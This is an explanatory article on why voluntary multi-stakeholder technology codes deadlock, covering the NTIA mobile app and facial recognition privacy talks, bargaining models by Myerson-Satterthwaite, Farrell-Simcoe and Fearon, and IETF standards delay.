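# Deadlock in voluntary multi-stakeholder codes of conduct for technology

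## What a voluntary code is and what counts as deadlock

A voluntary code of conduct is a written set of rules that organisations may adopt but have no legal duty to adopt. The usual way to write one for a new technology is a multi-stakeholder process, a negotiation in which companies, civil society groups and often public bodies are recognised parties. A convenor calls the parties together and runs the talks but cannot impose a result. Governments and standards bodies have used this method for mobile apps, facial recognition and web tracking. The safety commitments of AI developers, up to the White House accord of 2026, are closely related. The method often fails. Some talks collapse in public, and others produce a text but end in a dispute about whether anyone agreed to it.

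American privacy policy provides a well-documented trial of voluntary codes. In February 2012 the Obama White House published seven privacy principles in *Consumer Data Privacy in a Networked World*. It asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Department of Commerce, to convene talks that would turn the principles into codes for particular industries. The first talks, on mobile apps, produced a six-page code in July 2013, but the parties disagreed about what they had just done.

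### How a code differs from other rules

A voluntary code applies only to those who adopt it, whereas a law applies to everyone within its scope. The White House said that no company would have to follow a code it had not adopted. A company's own privacy policy is also voluntary, but the company writes it alone and can change it without anyone's consent. A negotiated code is written by several parties with opposed interests, which gives it credibility that a company's policy lacks but also allows each party to refuse to agree.

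The administration often compared its codes to the technical standards that make the internet work. Two law professors, Rubinstein and Hirsch (2012), found the comparison strained, for good reasons, in *Multistakeholder Process To Develop Consumer Data Privacy Codes of Conduct*. A company cannot stay in business if its product doesn't work with other companies' network equipment, so it comes to a standards meeting wanting a result. A company that ignores a privacy code can still sell a product that works and makes money. Engineers can also tell when a standard is finished by checking whether two independently built versions work together, while privacy negotiators have no such test.

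In co-regulation, the parties write a code and a law gives it some legal effect. Scholars often use the word more broadly, for any sharing of rule-making or enforcement between government and private parties, and Rubinstein and Hirsch count the 2012 plan as an example. The plan would also have met the narrower definition if Congress had passed the privacy statute the White House wanted. Under that statute, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, would have reviewed codes and exempted companies that followed an approved code from parts of the law. Congress never passed it, so only a general law against deception backed the codes.

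Legal backing does not guarantee that anyone will write a code, either. The European Union's data protection directive of 1995 invited trade associations to submit codes to the authorities for review. Nearly twenty years later, *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking* (Tene and Hughes, 2014) found only one code submitted for approval at the European level, from the direct marketing industry.

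### Who takes part, and why governments choose this route

The White House invited companies, trade groups, privacy and consumer advocates, academics, state attorneys general, police, prosecutors and crime victims. Balebako, Shay and Cranor, who took part in the app talks as academic experts on usable privacy, report in *Is Your Inseam a Biometric?* (2014) that most of the people who came were lobbyists, lawyers for interested companies and staff of consumer non-profits.

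The distance between these people is easiest to see in their dispute over the word "usability". The talks concerned a short notice telling users what data an app collects. Some representatives of app developers thought the notice had failed if it worried people and they did not download the app. Some consumer advocates thought a good notice should lead people to refuse apps whose data collection worried them. Both sides could therefore sincerely support a "usable" notice while disagreeing about what it should do.

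Trade associations can speak for their members but usually cannot promise that the members will adopt anything. Advocacy groups want real limits on data collection, and many would rather have a law. They also have little money and few staff. Jeff Chester of the Center for Digital Democracy, an advocacy group, complained afterwards that lobbyists made up the vast majority of the participants and that Apple, Google, Facebook and Amazon offered no insight into their own practices. Chester wrote in *Head in the Digital Sand* (2013) that advocates dropped their requests for more briefings partly because they did not want to look like the cause of delay. He was a disappointed participant, so his account needs some discounting, but the economic problem does not depend on it. The process relied on lobbyists to propose rules that would hurt their own clients.

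Regulators such as the FTC can advise during the talks and may have to enforce the resulting promises. The convenor mainly needs an agreement. NTIA was instructed to help the parties see their own positions and look for compromises, without substituting its judgment for theirs, so it could not insist on evidence that the companies preferred not to discuss.

The White House claimed that multi-stakeholder groups can make real progress within months, where regulation takes years, and that they bring in people who understand the technology. Europe's rule on cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a browser, shows how regulation can fall behind technology. The rule required opt-in, meaning that a website may not place a cookie until the user agrees. (Under opt-out, the website may place it until the user objects. Many disputes over codes are about which of the two should apply.)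 By the time the rule passed, as Tene and Hughes describe, companies were already moving to tracking methods that did not need cookies.

A government may also lack the votes for a law. Congress had been failing to pass general privacy bills since 1999, and 2012 was an election year. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford graduate student who took part in the Do Not Track talks on web tracking, gave Tene and Hughes a more cynical explanation. He said officials call for dialogue because it is easy, since it doesn't commit them to a position on the issue.

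### How a voluntary code can bind

A voluntary code creates no legal duty by itself, but in the United States a company that publicly says it has adopted one can be held to that statement. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, so the FTC can pursue a company for deception if it tells the public that it follows a code and then does not. *NTIA Mobile Apps Privacy Process Moves Forward* (2013), a client note from the law firm Wiley Rein, warned that a public pledge to follow the mobile app privacy code would be enforceable in this way.

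In August 2012 the FTC announced that Google would pay $22.5 million to settle charges involving users of Apple's Safari browser. Google had told these users that Safari's default settings would effectively opt them out of its advertising cookie but, according to the complaint, it bypassed the settings and placed the cookie anyway. The FTC also noted in the complaint that Google presented itself as a member of the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry group whose code requires members to disclose how they collect and use data.

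This is weaker evidence for the power of codes than it looks. The penalty was for breaking a 2011 FTC order in which Google had promised not to misrepresent its privacy practices, and the allegation about the industry code also rested on that promise, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. Google admitted nothing. The case shows that the FTC will treat membership of a code as a promise to consumers, but it is much less clear what a company with no earlier order against it would pay for breaking a code.

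Enforcement also gives companies a reason not to sign, because only a company that has joined a code can be charged with breaking it. The administration tried to make up for this by saying that the FTC would look favourably on companies that kept to a code. Rubinstein and Hirsch pointed out that favourable treatment is worth little to a company that has made no promise and so faces no such charge. Companies that already followed a milder industry code had another reason to stay away, since consumer groups would certainly try to make the new one stricter.

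### What counts as deadlock

Talks are deadlocked when no possible text would be acceptable to all the parties whose agreement the code needs. Talks are not deadlocked if such a text exists but the parties have yet to find it. Some participants' agreement is not needed, so their objections alone do not create a deadlock. Whose agreement is needed depends on the code's purpose. A code meant to change what apps tell their users needs the agreement of the companies that make apps. If it is also meant to reassure the public, it probably needs the agreement of some consumer groups too.

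"Stalemate" is close in meaning to "deadlock", but InforMEA's *Stalemate*, an entry in a United Nations glossary for treaty negotiators, defines it partly by lack of progress. Deadlocked parties may still meet every few weeks and settle dozens of small points, even though no version of the central term would satisfy them all.

Talks in this state end in one of five ways, or in some mixture of them:

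- The convenor or the parties abandon the talks. In February 2024 the British government gave up on a voluntary code for training AI on copyrighted works because its working group could not agree on one.
- One side walks out, as the Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of advertising trade groups, did from the Do Not Track talks in 2013.
- The parties dilute the text, which means that they reach agreement by leaving out or blurring the disputed term. The 2013 app code requires a notice about data collection and puts no limit on the collection.
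- Only some parties sign. The facial recognition talks closed in 2016 with a best practices document that, on the record in NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*, had the agreement of "a group of stakeholders".
- Rival codes appear. Advertising bodies ran their own opt-out programmes while the Do Not Track standard was still unfinished, as the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted at the time.

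Dilution is the difficult case. When everybody signs a code because it contains nothing to object to, there may still be no wording they would all accept on the dispute they came to settle. It therefore makes more sense to assess deadlock one question at a time. A code can succeed on the format of a notice while hiding a deadlock over what the notice has to reveal. Read literally, the definition rules out deadlock whenever a text exists that all the parties accept. That reading has some merit, because a thin code might be a foundation for a better one. The White House expected the parties to agree on parts of a code first and reach the hardest issues later.

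To find hidden deadlock, it helps to check whether the text commits any signatory to do something it was not already doing, and whether the signatories would all apply the text in the same way to the same concrete case.

### The mobile app code of 2013

NTIA held the first meeting on 12 July 2012. Its head, Lawrence Strickling, had picked app transparency because it seemed small enough to settle in a reasonable time. The group stopped drafting on 25 July 2013.

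Under NTIA's *Short Form Notice Code of Conduct* (2013), an app that adopts the code shows its users a short notice. The notice states which of eight types of data the app collects, including location, contacts, health information and "biometrics", and whether it shares user data with any of eight kinds of third party, such as advertising networks, data resellers and government bodies. The code exempts data that the developer has stripped of identifying details, contractors who may use the data only to provide a service to the app, and seven operational purposes, such as capping how often a user sees an advertisement. It encourages developers to show the notice before installation but does not require it. The Consumer Federation of America refused to support the code, partly because an app could pass data to an advertising network or social network owned by the same parent company without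 disclosing it. The World Privacy Forum, a privacy group that had helped with the drafting, called the code an incremental step forward in *WPF supports NTIA Short Form Notice Code of Conduct* (2013).

At the last meeting, NTIA polled the participants on the code. "Endorsing" it meant that a company intended to adopt it after developing and testing a notice, while "supporting" it carried no obligation to adopt or recommend it. Consumer Watchdog's *Effort To Craft Apps “Transparency Code” Shows Futility of Multi-Stakeholder Process* reports that two endorsed the code, 20 supported it, 17 wanted further consideration and one objected. Only two of the forty votes therefore came with a stated intention to use the code. Even these figures are uncertain, because the Consumer Federation complained that several people from one organisation could each vote, as BNA's *NTIA Process Yields Privacy Code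 Seen As Unfinished Product* reported. Strickling called the day a "seminal milestone", but a lawyer for the Digital Advertising Alliance told BNA that the text was not a finished consensus product.

A survey provides unusually direct evidence on whether the parties agreed about what the words meant. In May 2013 Balebako and colleagues showed 791 people descriptions of ten apps online and asked them to sort 52 examples of data and recipients into the categories of the April draft. For 23 of the examples, no category received more than 60% of the answers. Four of the negotiators took the same survey and also disagreed with one another. Two classified a customer's inseam measurement as biometrics, and the other two each chose something else. The final code kept the draft's definition of biometrics word for word.

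Four people are far too few for statistical claims, and the researchers made none. But events in the meetings support the same conclusion. When participants raised examples like these, the group moved on without settling them. Its usability subgroup never ran a study, and some members argued against testing the wording because it had been so hard to agree on. The researchers could not mark answers right or wrong, because the talks had produced "concessions but not necessarily agreement on the terms and their meanings".

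Few organisations adopted the code. NTIA's *Statement from Assistant Secretary Strickling on Enhanced Privacy Notices* (2014), issued a year after the vote, named five that had released, tested or implemented notices based on it. Two were trade associations, the Application Developers Alliance and ACT, and a third, TRUSTe, sold privacy certification. The other two were Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, and Lookout, a mobile security firm. Verizon and AT&T had supported the code in 2013, but neither is on the list.

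The code barely passes the first check, because a company that adopted it would have to show a notice that it might not otherwise have shown. It seems to fail the second. Most of the companies whose consent the code needed never committed to using it, which was the form of consent that counted. The talks succeeded on the layout of a notice, but ended in a hidden deadlock over what apps must tell people about their data, with both dilution and partial adoption.

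## Why a deal may not exist, or may come late

The mobile app talks ended with a code that few companies ever used. Two different problems could have caused this. There may have been no rule about data that was strict enough for the advocates and cheap enough for the companies, or there may have been one that the parties still hadn't reached after a year of meetings. Economists and political scientists who study bargaining treat these as separate problems, and start by asking what each party would have if the talks failed.

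### When a deal exists

A party's outside option is what it expects to get if the talks fail. A company might expect a law stricter than the code, or several more years without any rule. Advocates might expect the same law, or nothing except the freedom to keep campaigning. The bargaining range is the set of agreements that every party prefers to its outside option, and when it is empty, the talks are deadlocked.

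Suppose industry and advocates are negotiating a code of strictness s, which would cost industry s and be worth s to the advocates. If the talks fail, the legislature passes a law with probability p. The law would cost industry 12 but be worth only 8 to the advocates, because some of the money would go to lawyers, paperwork and requirements that protect nobody. The advocates would also lose 1 in credibility by endorsing any code, since some of their supporters would see it as a surrender.

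If the talks fail, industry loses 12p on average, so it will accept any code with s up to 12p. The advocates gain 8p on average from failure and s − 1 from a code, so they need s to be at least 8p + 1. A range of codes that both sides would accept therefore exists only if 12p is greater than 8p + 1, which means p must be above 0.25.

| Chance of a law (p) | Industry accepts up to | Advocates need at least | Bargaining range |
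|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.8 | none |
| 0.25 | 3 | 3 | none (both sides are indifferent at 3) |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5 | between 5 and 6 |
| 0.9 | 10.8 | 8.2 | between 8.2 and 10.8 |

A stronger threat of law makes the advocates more demanding, which might seem to make agreement harder. But it raises industry's limit faster, by 12 for each unit of p against 8 for the advocates. The difference of 4 is the part of the law's cost that benefits nobody, and a code lets the two sides avoid that waste and share the saving. If the law cost industry only 8, its limit would be 8p, the advocates would still need 8p + 1, and no threat could open a range. So fear of a law isn't enough. The code also has to protect people more cheaply than the law would. (A legislature can make failure more costly on purpose with a penalty default, a fallback rule unattractive enough that a party has reason to negotiate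 its way out.)

The credibility advocates lose by endorsing a code matters most when a law is unlikely. If they lost none, there would be a range of possible deals at every p above zero. At p = 0.1 it would run from 0.8 to 1.2, so the parties could agree only on a code that required very little. A convenor can reduce the loss by offering a weaker form of approval, as NTIA did when it let people "support" the app code, but this makes agreement less informative as well as easier to reach. A low p probably fits the app talks too, given Congress's record on privacy bills, although nobody measured how likely the negotiators thought a law was.

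Differences in those beliefs can be enough to rule out a deal. Suppose industry thinks that p is 0.3 and the advocates think it is 0.5. Industry will go no higher than 3.6 and the advocates will take no less than 5, so there is no deal. A deal would exist if both sides believed 0.3 (between 3.4 and 3.6) or both believed 0.5, but each side is too hopeful about what will happen without a code. A convenor could try to bring the two forecasts together, perhaps by asking legislative staff to brief everyone. This might backfire, because if an honest briefing put the chance of a law at 0.1, there would again be no deal that both sides would accept.

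The example treats industry as one party, which makes a deal look easier than it is. Companies have different costs, so they differ in how strict a code they would agree to. A code that needs all of them can be no stricter than the least willing one will accept. Rival AI developers face a further difficulty, because how much each loses by holding back depends on what the others do.

### When the parties hide their limits

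Suppose that p is 0.5, both sides know it, and both would accept any code between 5 and 6. Industry still knows its own costs better than the advocates do, and it has a reason to exaggerate them. If it persuades the advocates that it will go no higher than 5.1, it will probably get a weaker code than if they knew it would accept 6. The advocates have the same reason to overstate what their supporters demand. When both sides exaggerate, they can miss a deal both would have accepted.

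Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that in a simple setting no procedure can solve the problem completely, even one that uses a trusted mediator to collect confidential figures from each side. In this setting, a seller owns one object and a buyer wants it. Each knows what the object is worth to them and regards the other's value as a random draw, independent of their own. Either can refuse to take part, and no outsider contributes money. If the possible values overlap, so that nobody can be sure in advance who values the object more, no procedure produces a trade whenever the buyer values it more.

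The proof only needs to examine honest procedures, because any bargaining procedure has an equivalent in which both people report their true values to a mediator and have no reason to lie. A buyer who values the object highly will pretend to value it less unless honesty leaves that buyer with some profit, and a seller who would accept a low price needs a similar reward. Over all the possible cases, these rewards add up to more than the trades are worth, so either some worthwhile trades fail or an outsider has to pay the difference.

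Myerson and Satterthwaite worked out the case where each value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Under the best possible procedure, the buyer and seller trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter. As a result, 7 out of 16 worthwhile trades fail, but these are the trades with the least to gain and account for only about 16% of the total gains. McAfee (2007) showed in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that, in a wider class of cases where the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value, private information destroys at most half of the possible gains. So hidden limits mostly threaten deals where the range is narrow, like the one between 5 and 6.

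The theorem fits the invented example fairly well. The advocates are selling their endorsement, industry is buying it, and strictness is the price, since each extra unit takes 1 from industry and gives 1 to the advocates. In real codes, one rule may burden companies little and help users a lot, while another does the opposite, so the parties can change the total benefit as well as how they divide it. A textbook page, *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, cites work by McAfee showing that the impossibility can disappear when the parties trade a continuous quantity instead of a single object, and work by McAfee and Philip Reny showing that the distribution of information also matters. Lobbyists and advocates follow the same news from the legislature, so their private estimates are unlikely to be fully independent.

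Adding a second issue, so that each side can give way on one, does not always help negotiators reach a deal. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, found that when each party starts with one of two different items, fully efficient agreement is possible if the items are worth more together than separately, because each party is keen to complete the pair. It is impossible if they are worth less together. When one party starts with both items, the results are reversed.

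A company that controls both the collection and the sharing of its users' data resembles the owner of both items. If collecting the data is worth much more to the company when it can also share them, adding the second issue to the talks does not remove the problem. The favourable case for a single owner is also narrower than it sounds, because it may require the owner to gain from giving up one item, as with a patent that costs more to maintain than it earns. Figueroa and Skreta also assume that the parties can pay each other, which negotiators of a code can rarely do.

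### Waiting for the other side to give in

In many committees the choice comes down to two drafts, which leaves less room for small concessions than haggling over a price, so each side waits for the other to withdraw. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) models it for organisations that write technical standards by consensus, meaning that nobody important keeps up a serious objection. Paying one side to withdraw would be quicker, but these organisations discourage it because payments between competitors might breach antitrust law and firms might submit weak proposals in the hope of being bought off.

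In the model, two firms each sponsor a proposal and privately know how good it is. Both prefer either proposal to none. The winner gets a share W of the chosen proposal's value and the loser gets a smaller share L. Farrell and Simcoe measure vested interest as v = (W − L)/L, which is 0 when winning brings no private advantage and 1 when the winner gets twice as much as the loser. A firm with a good proposal gains more by holding out, so it waits longer, and the better proposal wins.

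Holding out until one side concedes is a slow way to find out which proposal is better. Suppose that quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and that the firms discount the future by 10% a year. Farrell and Simcoe's formula then implies that a firm with a middling proposal holds out for almost three years if the winner gets twice the loser's share, and for more than eight and a half years if the winner gets four times as much. If the shares are equal, so that neither firm has a vested interest, it concedes at once.

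When vested interest is strong enough, both firms would do better on average if someone tossed a coin on the first day to choose between their proposals. A neutral participant can often improve on that by letting the firms wait for a while, so that the sponsors of the worst proposals drop out, and then choosing at random. The neutral participant doesn't need to know anything about quality, but it needs the power to decide, which NTIA lacked in the app talks.

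There is less reason to think that waiting selects the better text for a code of conduct. Farrell and Simcoe acknowledge that firms may be patient for reasons other than quality, and that large firms may be less eager for a standard than small ones. A company that already sells its product without a code loses little from another year of meetings. An advocacy group with a few staff members must pay for that year from a small budget, so the companies can probably wait longer, whatever the merits of their draft.

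### Why a lasting deal is harder to reach

Diplomats have long experience of waiting for a deal, because no higher authority can impose a treaty on states. Political scientists had argued that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, since each can punish the other later for cheating. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepted this but pointed out that states must first agree on which deal to make. Expecting a long relationship makes that choice harder, because the side that gets the better terms will benefit from them for longer.

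Fearon's model has two states and two possible deals. Both states prefer either deal to none, but each has a different favourite, and each pays a cost for every year without agreement. On a scale from 0 to 1, state 1 values the deals at x and y, where x is the larger, and state 2 values them at 1 − x and 1 − y. The yearly costs of having no deal are c₁ and c₂, and both states discount the future at a yearly rate r. If they do not settle immediately, the average delay is

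(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

The delay grows with x − y, the difference between the two deals, and shrinks as the losses from having no deal rise. It also grows as r falls, because more patient parties value many years of better terms more highly and lose less by conceding next year instead of now.

In Fearon's illustration, winning is 20% better than taking the worse deal, and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. The states then agree within a year about 63% of the time, and the average delay is one year. With the same costs, the average delay rises to two years at a discount rate of 5% and ten years at 1%. These figures describe the slowest outcome the model allows, so the parties may well settle sooner.

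Some of Fearon's evidence comes from trade talks. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, negotiators made the key concessions only in the last days before the American government's negotiating authority from Congress expired in 1967. In the Uruguay Round, about two decades later, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass three times while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Fearon argued that they fought so hard over the terms because they expected the agreement to bind them.

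Arms control in the 1950s is harder to classify, because scholars have disagreed about whether any deal was possible. Matthew Evangelista concluded that most American officials preferred an unlimited arms race to any conceivable agreement with the Soviet Union. If so, the bargaining range was empty. Fearon thought they were holding out for better terms. He cited a 1955 memo in which the Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Fearon's reading seems right for Dulles, who plainly expected a better deal later. But the evidence for it comes from a private memo, and in public a party that is waiting for better terms behaves much like one that wants no deal.

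Fearon identified limits to the argument. His model allows only two deals. If the parties could offer any compromise and knew each other's costs, standard models predict that they would agree at once. If they didn't know each other's costs, either quick agreement or long delay would be possible in theory. Fearon also had no good measure of how much leaders discount the future, so his evidence consists of broad comparisons, such as between long stalemates over borders and quick agreements among central banks to steady a currency.

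By this argument, stronger enforcement makes a voluntary code more valuable but also gives companies more reason to fight over every line. If nobody expects enforcement, the parties in Fearon's model have no reason to bargain seriously, and they may sign something vague for political purposes. A code with an expiry date might be easier to agree on than a permanent one, for the same reason that central banks agree quickly.

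Fearon noted that holdouts face some pressure to settle when more than two parties negotiate, because the others may make a deal without them. France and Germany used this threat against Britain in the 1980s, when the European Community was negotiating its single market. The threat works only against parties the deal does not need. A company may be happy to be left out of a voluntary code. Advocates have more to fear, because companies can publish a code without them.

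### How much delay commercial interests cause

Internet standards offer a rare chance to measure this kind of delay. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's technical standards and keeps public records of its drafts and emails. In the early 1990s, most of its members were academics and government researchers. As the internet became commercial, the share of participants from private companies rose from about 50% in 1993 to more than 80% in 2001. In *Standard Setting Committees*, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012, Simcoe (2010) asked whether this change slowed the committees.

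Simcoe collected 2,601 drafts that committees received between 1993 and 2003 and revised at least once. He measured conflict with what he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio, the percentage of email domains on a committee's mailing list that belonged to commercial organisations in the year before a draft arrived. The more commercial the committee, the more likely a standard was to help some members' products and hurt others'.

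Commercial committees might also have handled harder technical problems, so Simcoe used a second kind of IETF document as a control. Some drafts become standards, which the IETF endorses. Others go through the same publication process, often in the same committee, but are published as informational or experimental documents without an endorsement, so companies have little reason to fight over them. If commercial committees were slow only because their work was difficult, both kinds of document should have taken longer in those committees.

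Only the standards took longer as commercial participation rose. Each additional percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, compared with the change for the unendorsed documents. Participation rose by 30 points over the period, which implies a delay of about eight months for standards that took a little over two years on average. The estimate falls to 5.4 days when Simcoe compares documents only within the same committee, and rises to 12.3 days when he corrects for the possibility that authors moved controversial drafts off the standards track. The direction of the effect therefore looks solid, but its size is less certain.

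Drafts with academic or non-profit authors were delayed by an extra three to six months in most versions of the analysis. Simcoe suggests that these authors were less able or less willing to make concessions. A large company can give way on one standard in return for help with another, or offer to license its patents, whereas a university researcher who cares about a single standard has little to trade. The evidence for this extra delay is weaker than for the main result, because it is no longer statistically significant in the comparison within committees.

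The study measures how long agreement takes when nearly everyone wants some agreement, which is usually true of technical standards but often not of privacy codes. Simcoe thought the findings could extend to codes of conduct, but warned that problems there might take other forms, such as poor compliance or competing codes. The IETF figures are therefore good evidence that commercial stakes slow consensus, but they give little indication of how often no deal on a code is possible.

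### What if a party won't trade?

Many advocates would object to this way of describing their position. Someone who believes that people have a right to decide whether a company collects their data doesn't think a code that halves the number of violations is half as good as one that ends them. Farrell and Simcoe mention research on "repugnance", the ethical norms that stop people from paying for certain things, as one reason why a payment that would settle a dispute may never happen. The slow progress of non-profit authors at the IETF is consistent with people refusing on principle to compromise, but it is equally consistent with their having nothing to offer.

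The model can represent some of this by treating a principle as a minimum that does not fall when the chance of a law falls. Suppose the advocates in the invented example will never accept a code weaker than 7. Industry accepts up to 12p, so a deal now requires p to be above about 0.58 instead of 0.25. The threat of a law still helps at that point, but only by making industry willing to accept a stronger code. If the principle rules out every code that industry could accept under any threat, no deal is possible, and more meetings or a better mediator will not help.

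The model can also handle disputes that have no middle option, such as the choice between opt-in and opt-out for cookies. Suppose an opt-out rule has a strictness of 3 and an opt-in rule 8, with nothing in between. At p = 0.5, both parties would accept anything between 5 and 6, but neither rule is in that range. They might still find a deal by adding other terms, such as a shorter limit on how long companies may keep the data, if the advocates accept those terms as compensation, which someone who regards consent as a right may not.

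The model cannot be used to explain where the minimum comes from or to judge whether the advocates are right to insist on it. It also offers no easy way to tell a principle from a bluff, since a party that merely wants better terms has good reason to call its demand a principle. The most useful evidence is how a party responds when its outside option changes. Advocates who were bargaining should settle for less once a privacy bill has died in the legislature. If they keep exactly the same demand, then probably either they meant it or their supporters would have punished them for retreating, and the difference matters little to the companies.

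## Disputes over consent: the US facial recognition talks, 2013–2016

After the mobile app code, NTIA turned to facial recognition, software that identifies people from images of their faces. These talks broke down in June 2015 over whether companies should have to ask people's permission before using it on them. A rule on permission is hard to compromise on because it decides whether companies can use the software on people who have neither agreed nor objected.

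### Why the default matters so much

Suppose a photo service has a million users and only one in ten ever changes a privacy setting. The service can recognise about 900,000 people if face recognition is on until a user objects, but only about 100,000 if it is off until a user agrees. These figures are invented, but people do tend to leave settings alone. A tool that suggests names for the people in a photo isn't much use if it recognises only one friend in ten. A company can build recognition into its basic product under an opt-out rule, but under an opt-in rule it has to persuade users one at a time to turn it on.

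In 2015 Facebook, with more than a billion users, ran face recognition on an opt-out basis, while Google and Microsoft used opt-in, according to DW's *Tech industry wants your face, but not your permission* (2015). A common rule would therefore have forced some companies to rebuild a product and required almost no change from others. Participants in the Do Not Track talks also fought over a default.

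The choice is complicated because facial recognition works in steps. A system first detects a face in an image, then measures it to make a template, a set of numbers describing that face. It may store the template, which the negotiators called enrolment, or compare it with templates already on file. A shop can't tell whether a passer-by has agreed to recognition until it has made a template and looked for a match. If the rule required permission for every template, the shop could hardly recognise even the customers who had signed up, because it would have to scan everyone else to find them. A rule that covered only storage would let the shop scan everybody and discard the templates that had no match. NTIA (2014) compiled a list of issues from participants that separated these steps and included the question of whether consent was possible or appropriate at each. So there was some room to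 compromise on which step needed permission, even if there was little on the default itself.

### From the first meeting to the walkout

In December 2013 NTIA announced that it wanted a voluntary but enforceable code applying the White House's privacy principles to commercial facial recognition. The first meeting took place on 6 February 2014. Consumer Watchdog's *NTIA Gathers Stakeholders For Facial Recognition Talks* records that Strickling, the head of NTIA, told participants "We are not regulators".

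The parties began far apart, as their submissions in NTIA's *Proposed Principles that Might be Incorporated into a Code of Conduct* (2014) show. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wanted companies to get informed, written and specific consent before enrolling anyone. TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, would have let businesses use the software on their own property if people knew about it. Two trade associations, ACT and NetChoice, proposed "appropriate choices" for consumers without specifying them. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, another trade association, wanted the group to look for solutions where it found actual harm. The ACLU also asked signatories to acknowledge that no voluntary code could fully protect people without legislation. This was a difficult request for companies that had joined the talks partly to avoid legislation.

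By July 2014 the list of issues had 19 entries, including the danger that people would end up in commercial databases without knowing it and that a code would get in the way of useful products. According to Eggerton, in *NTIA Stakeholders Face Facial Recognition Decisions*, NTIA told participants after the tenth meeting, in December 2014, that two key questions were still open: whether to make an exception for preventing fraud and theft, and whether recognition should be on or off by default for all other uses. The group did not meet again for almost six months.

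NTIA's *Agenda* (2015) for the 11 June meeting set aside the first two hours for these questions. The advocates proposed that companies should generally get permission before using facial recognition to identify someone, with exceptions. Trade groups for technology companies, advertisers and retailers rejected this, as did the representatives of Facebook and Microsoft, according to Alvaro Bedoya, who directed a privacy centre at Georgetown University's law school and described the meeting in Slate (2015). The advocates then tried a much narrower case, in which a company wants to use facial recognition to identify by name a person who is walking down a public street and has never heard of the company. They asked whether any company or trade group in the room would agree that this required consent, and nobody answered.

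The privacy groups left that meeting early. On 16 June, all nine advocates who had taken part throughout withdrew from the talks, after 16 months, 11 meetings and, by Bedoya's count, about 40 hours of work. They included the ACLU, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Consumer Federation of America and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). In a joint statement published by EFF, they said industry had been "unable to agree on any concrete scenario" in which companies should need permission.

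Carl Szabo, NetChoice's policy counsel, was more optimistic. He said in CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards* that the group was nearly ready to start drafting, and that every standard under discussion would limit business in some way. Both accounts may be right, since the parties could have made progress on notices and data security but none on consent. The account of the silence comes from the people who asked the question, but it is consistent with Szabo's remarks. *Consumer Groups Back Out of Federal Talks on Face Recognition*, a *New York Times* report reprinted by Consumer Watchdog, says he expected consensus on transparency, notice, security and sharing, a list that did not include permission.

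The advocates had reduced their demands from written consent in 2014 to a general rule with exceptions, and then to a single scenario. This suggests they were bargaining and could accept less than they first asked for. They still may not have signed a code that protected only pedestrians, but they never had to make that decision.

### The talks without the advocates

NTIA said it was disappointed and continued the talks. *Consumer Groups Opt Out of Facial Recognition Talks*, in Broadcasting & Cable, quotes its spokesperson as saying that a working group would take up some of the "thorniest" privacy topics. Bedoya replied that the process no longer had a "multi" in it. In July 2015 the remaining participants compared two drafts, one from NetChoice. NetChoice's *Facebook Urges Dismissal of Photo-Tagging Class Suit* shows that by November Szabo was describing a text based on "transparency, control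 over sharing, and data security". The participants approved a final version on 15 June 2016.

NTIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use* phrases most of its provisions as things companies are "encouraged to" do. These include publishing a policy on face data and posting a notice where they use the software on their premises. Companies are also encouraged to consider several factors before deploying it, including "voluntary or involuntary enrollment", so a company could consider the matter, choose involuntary enrolment and still be following the recommendations. Companies that identify people are encouraged to let them control the sharing of their face templates, but only with unaffiliated third parties that don't already have the templates. Security uses are exempt, as is software that only counts visitors or estimates their ages. One footnote advises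 companies on handling "personal wellness data" and appears to be left over from a document on another subject.

Bedoya and seven consumer and privacy groups published a reply the same day, which U.S. PIRG's *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016) reproduces. They pointed out that the text never encourages companies to ask for consent, or to let people review, correct or delete their templates. It only encourages companies that already offer these options to say so. The one merit the critics saw in the document was that it helped make the case for a law. Michelle De Mooy of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Roberts (2016), in *Tech Industry’s Facial Recognition Plan Bashed by Privacy Groups*, that the document was "vague" and "toothless", and complained that nobody had tried to bring the public interest groups back. Szabo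 told Broadcasting & Cable, in *Agreement Struck on Facial Recognition Best Practices*, that developers now had "rules of the road".

The critics read the text accurately. The 2013 app code at least required a notice, while the facial recognition document commits a company to almost nothing it wasn't already doing. NTIA had wanted an enforceable code, but it would be very hard to prove that a company had failed to consider something. The people who stayed could agree because they were not deadlocked with each other.

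### The case for asking first, and industry's replies

In their joint statement, the advocates argued that in many contexts a company should recognise people only after they have actively agreed. They reasoned that people can change a password or a credit card number but not the dimensions of their face, so misuse of a template can follow someone for life. They added that cameras can capture a face from a distance and in secret, and that people have a right to control who gets sensitive information about them.

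The permanence of faces makes misuse more serious but doesn't by itself favour opt-in, since a company might respond with better security. Secrecy is a stronger argument against opt-out, because people can't object to a camera they don't know about. But a clear sign at the door and an easy way to refuse would remove much of the secrecy, and TechFreedom was offering something like the sign. The advocates needed the claim about rights to justify requiring permission as well as notice, and a trade association could reject that claim without disputing any fact about cameras.

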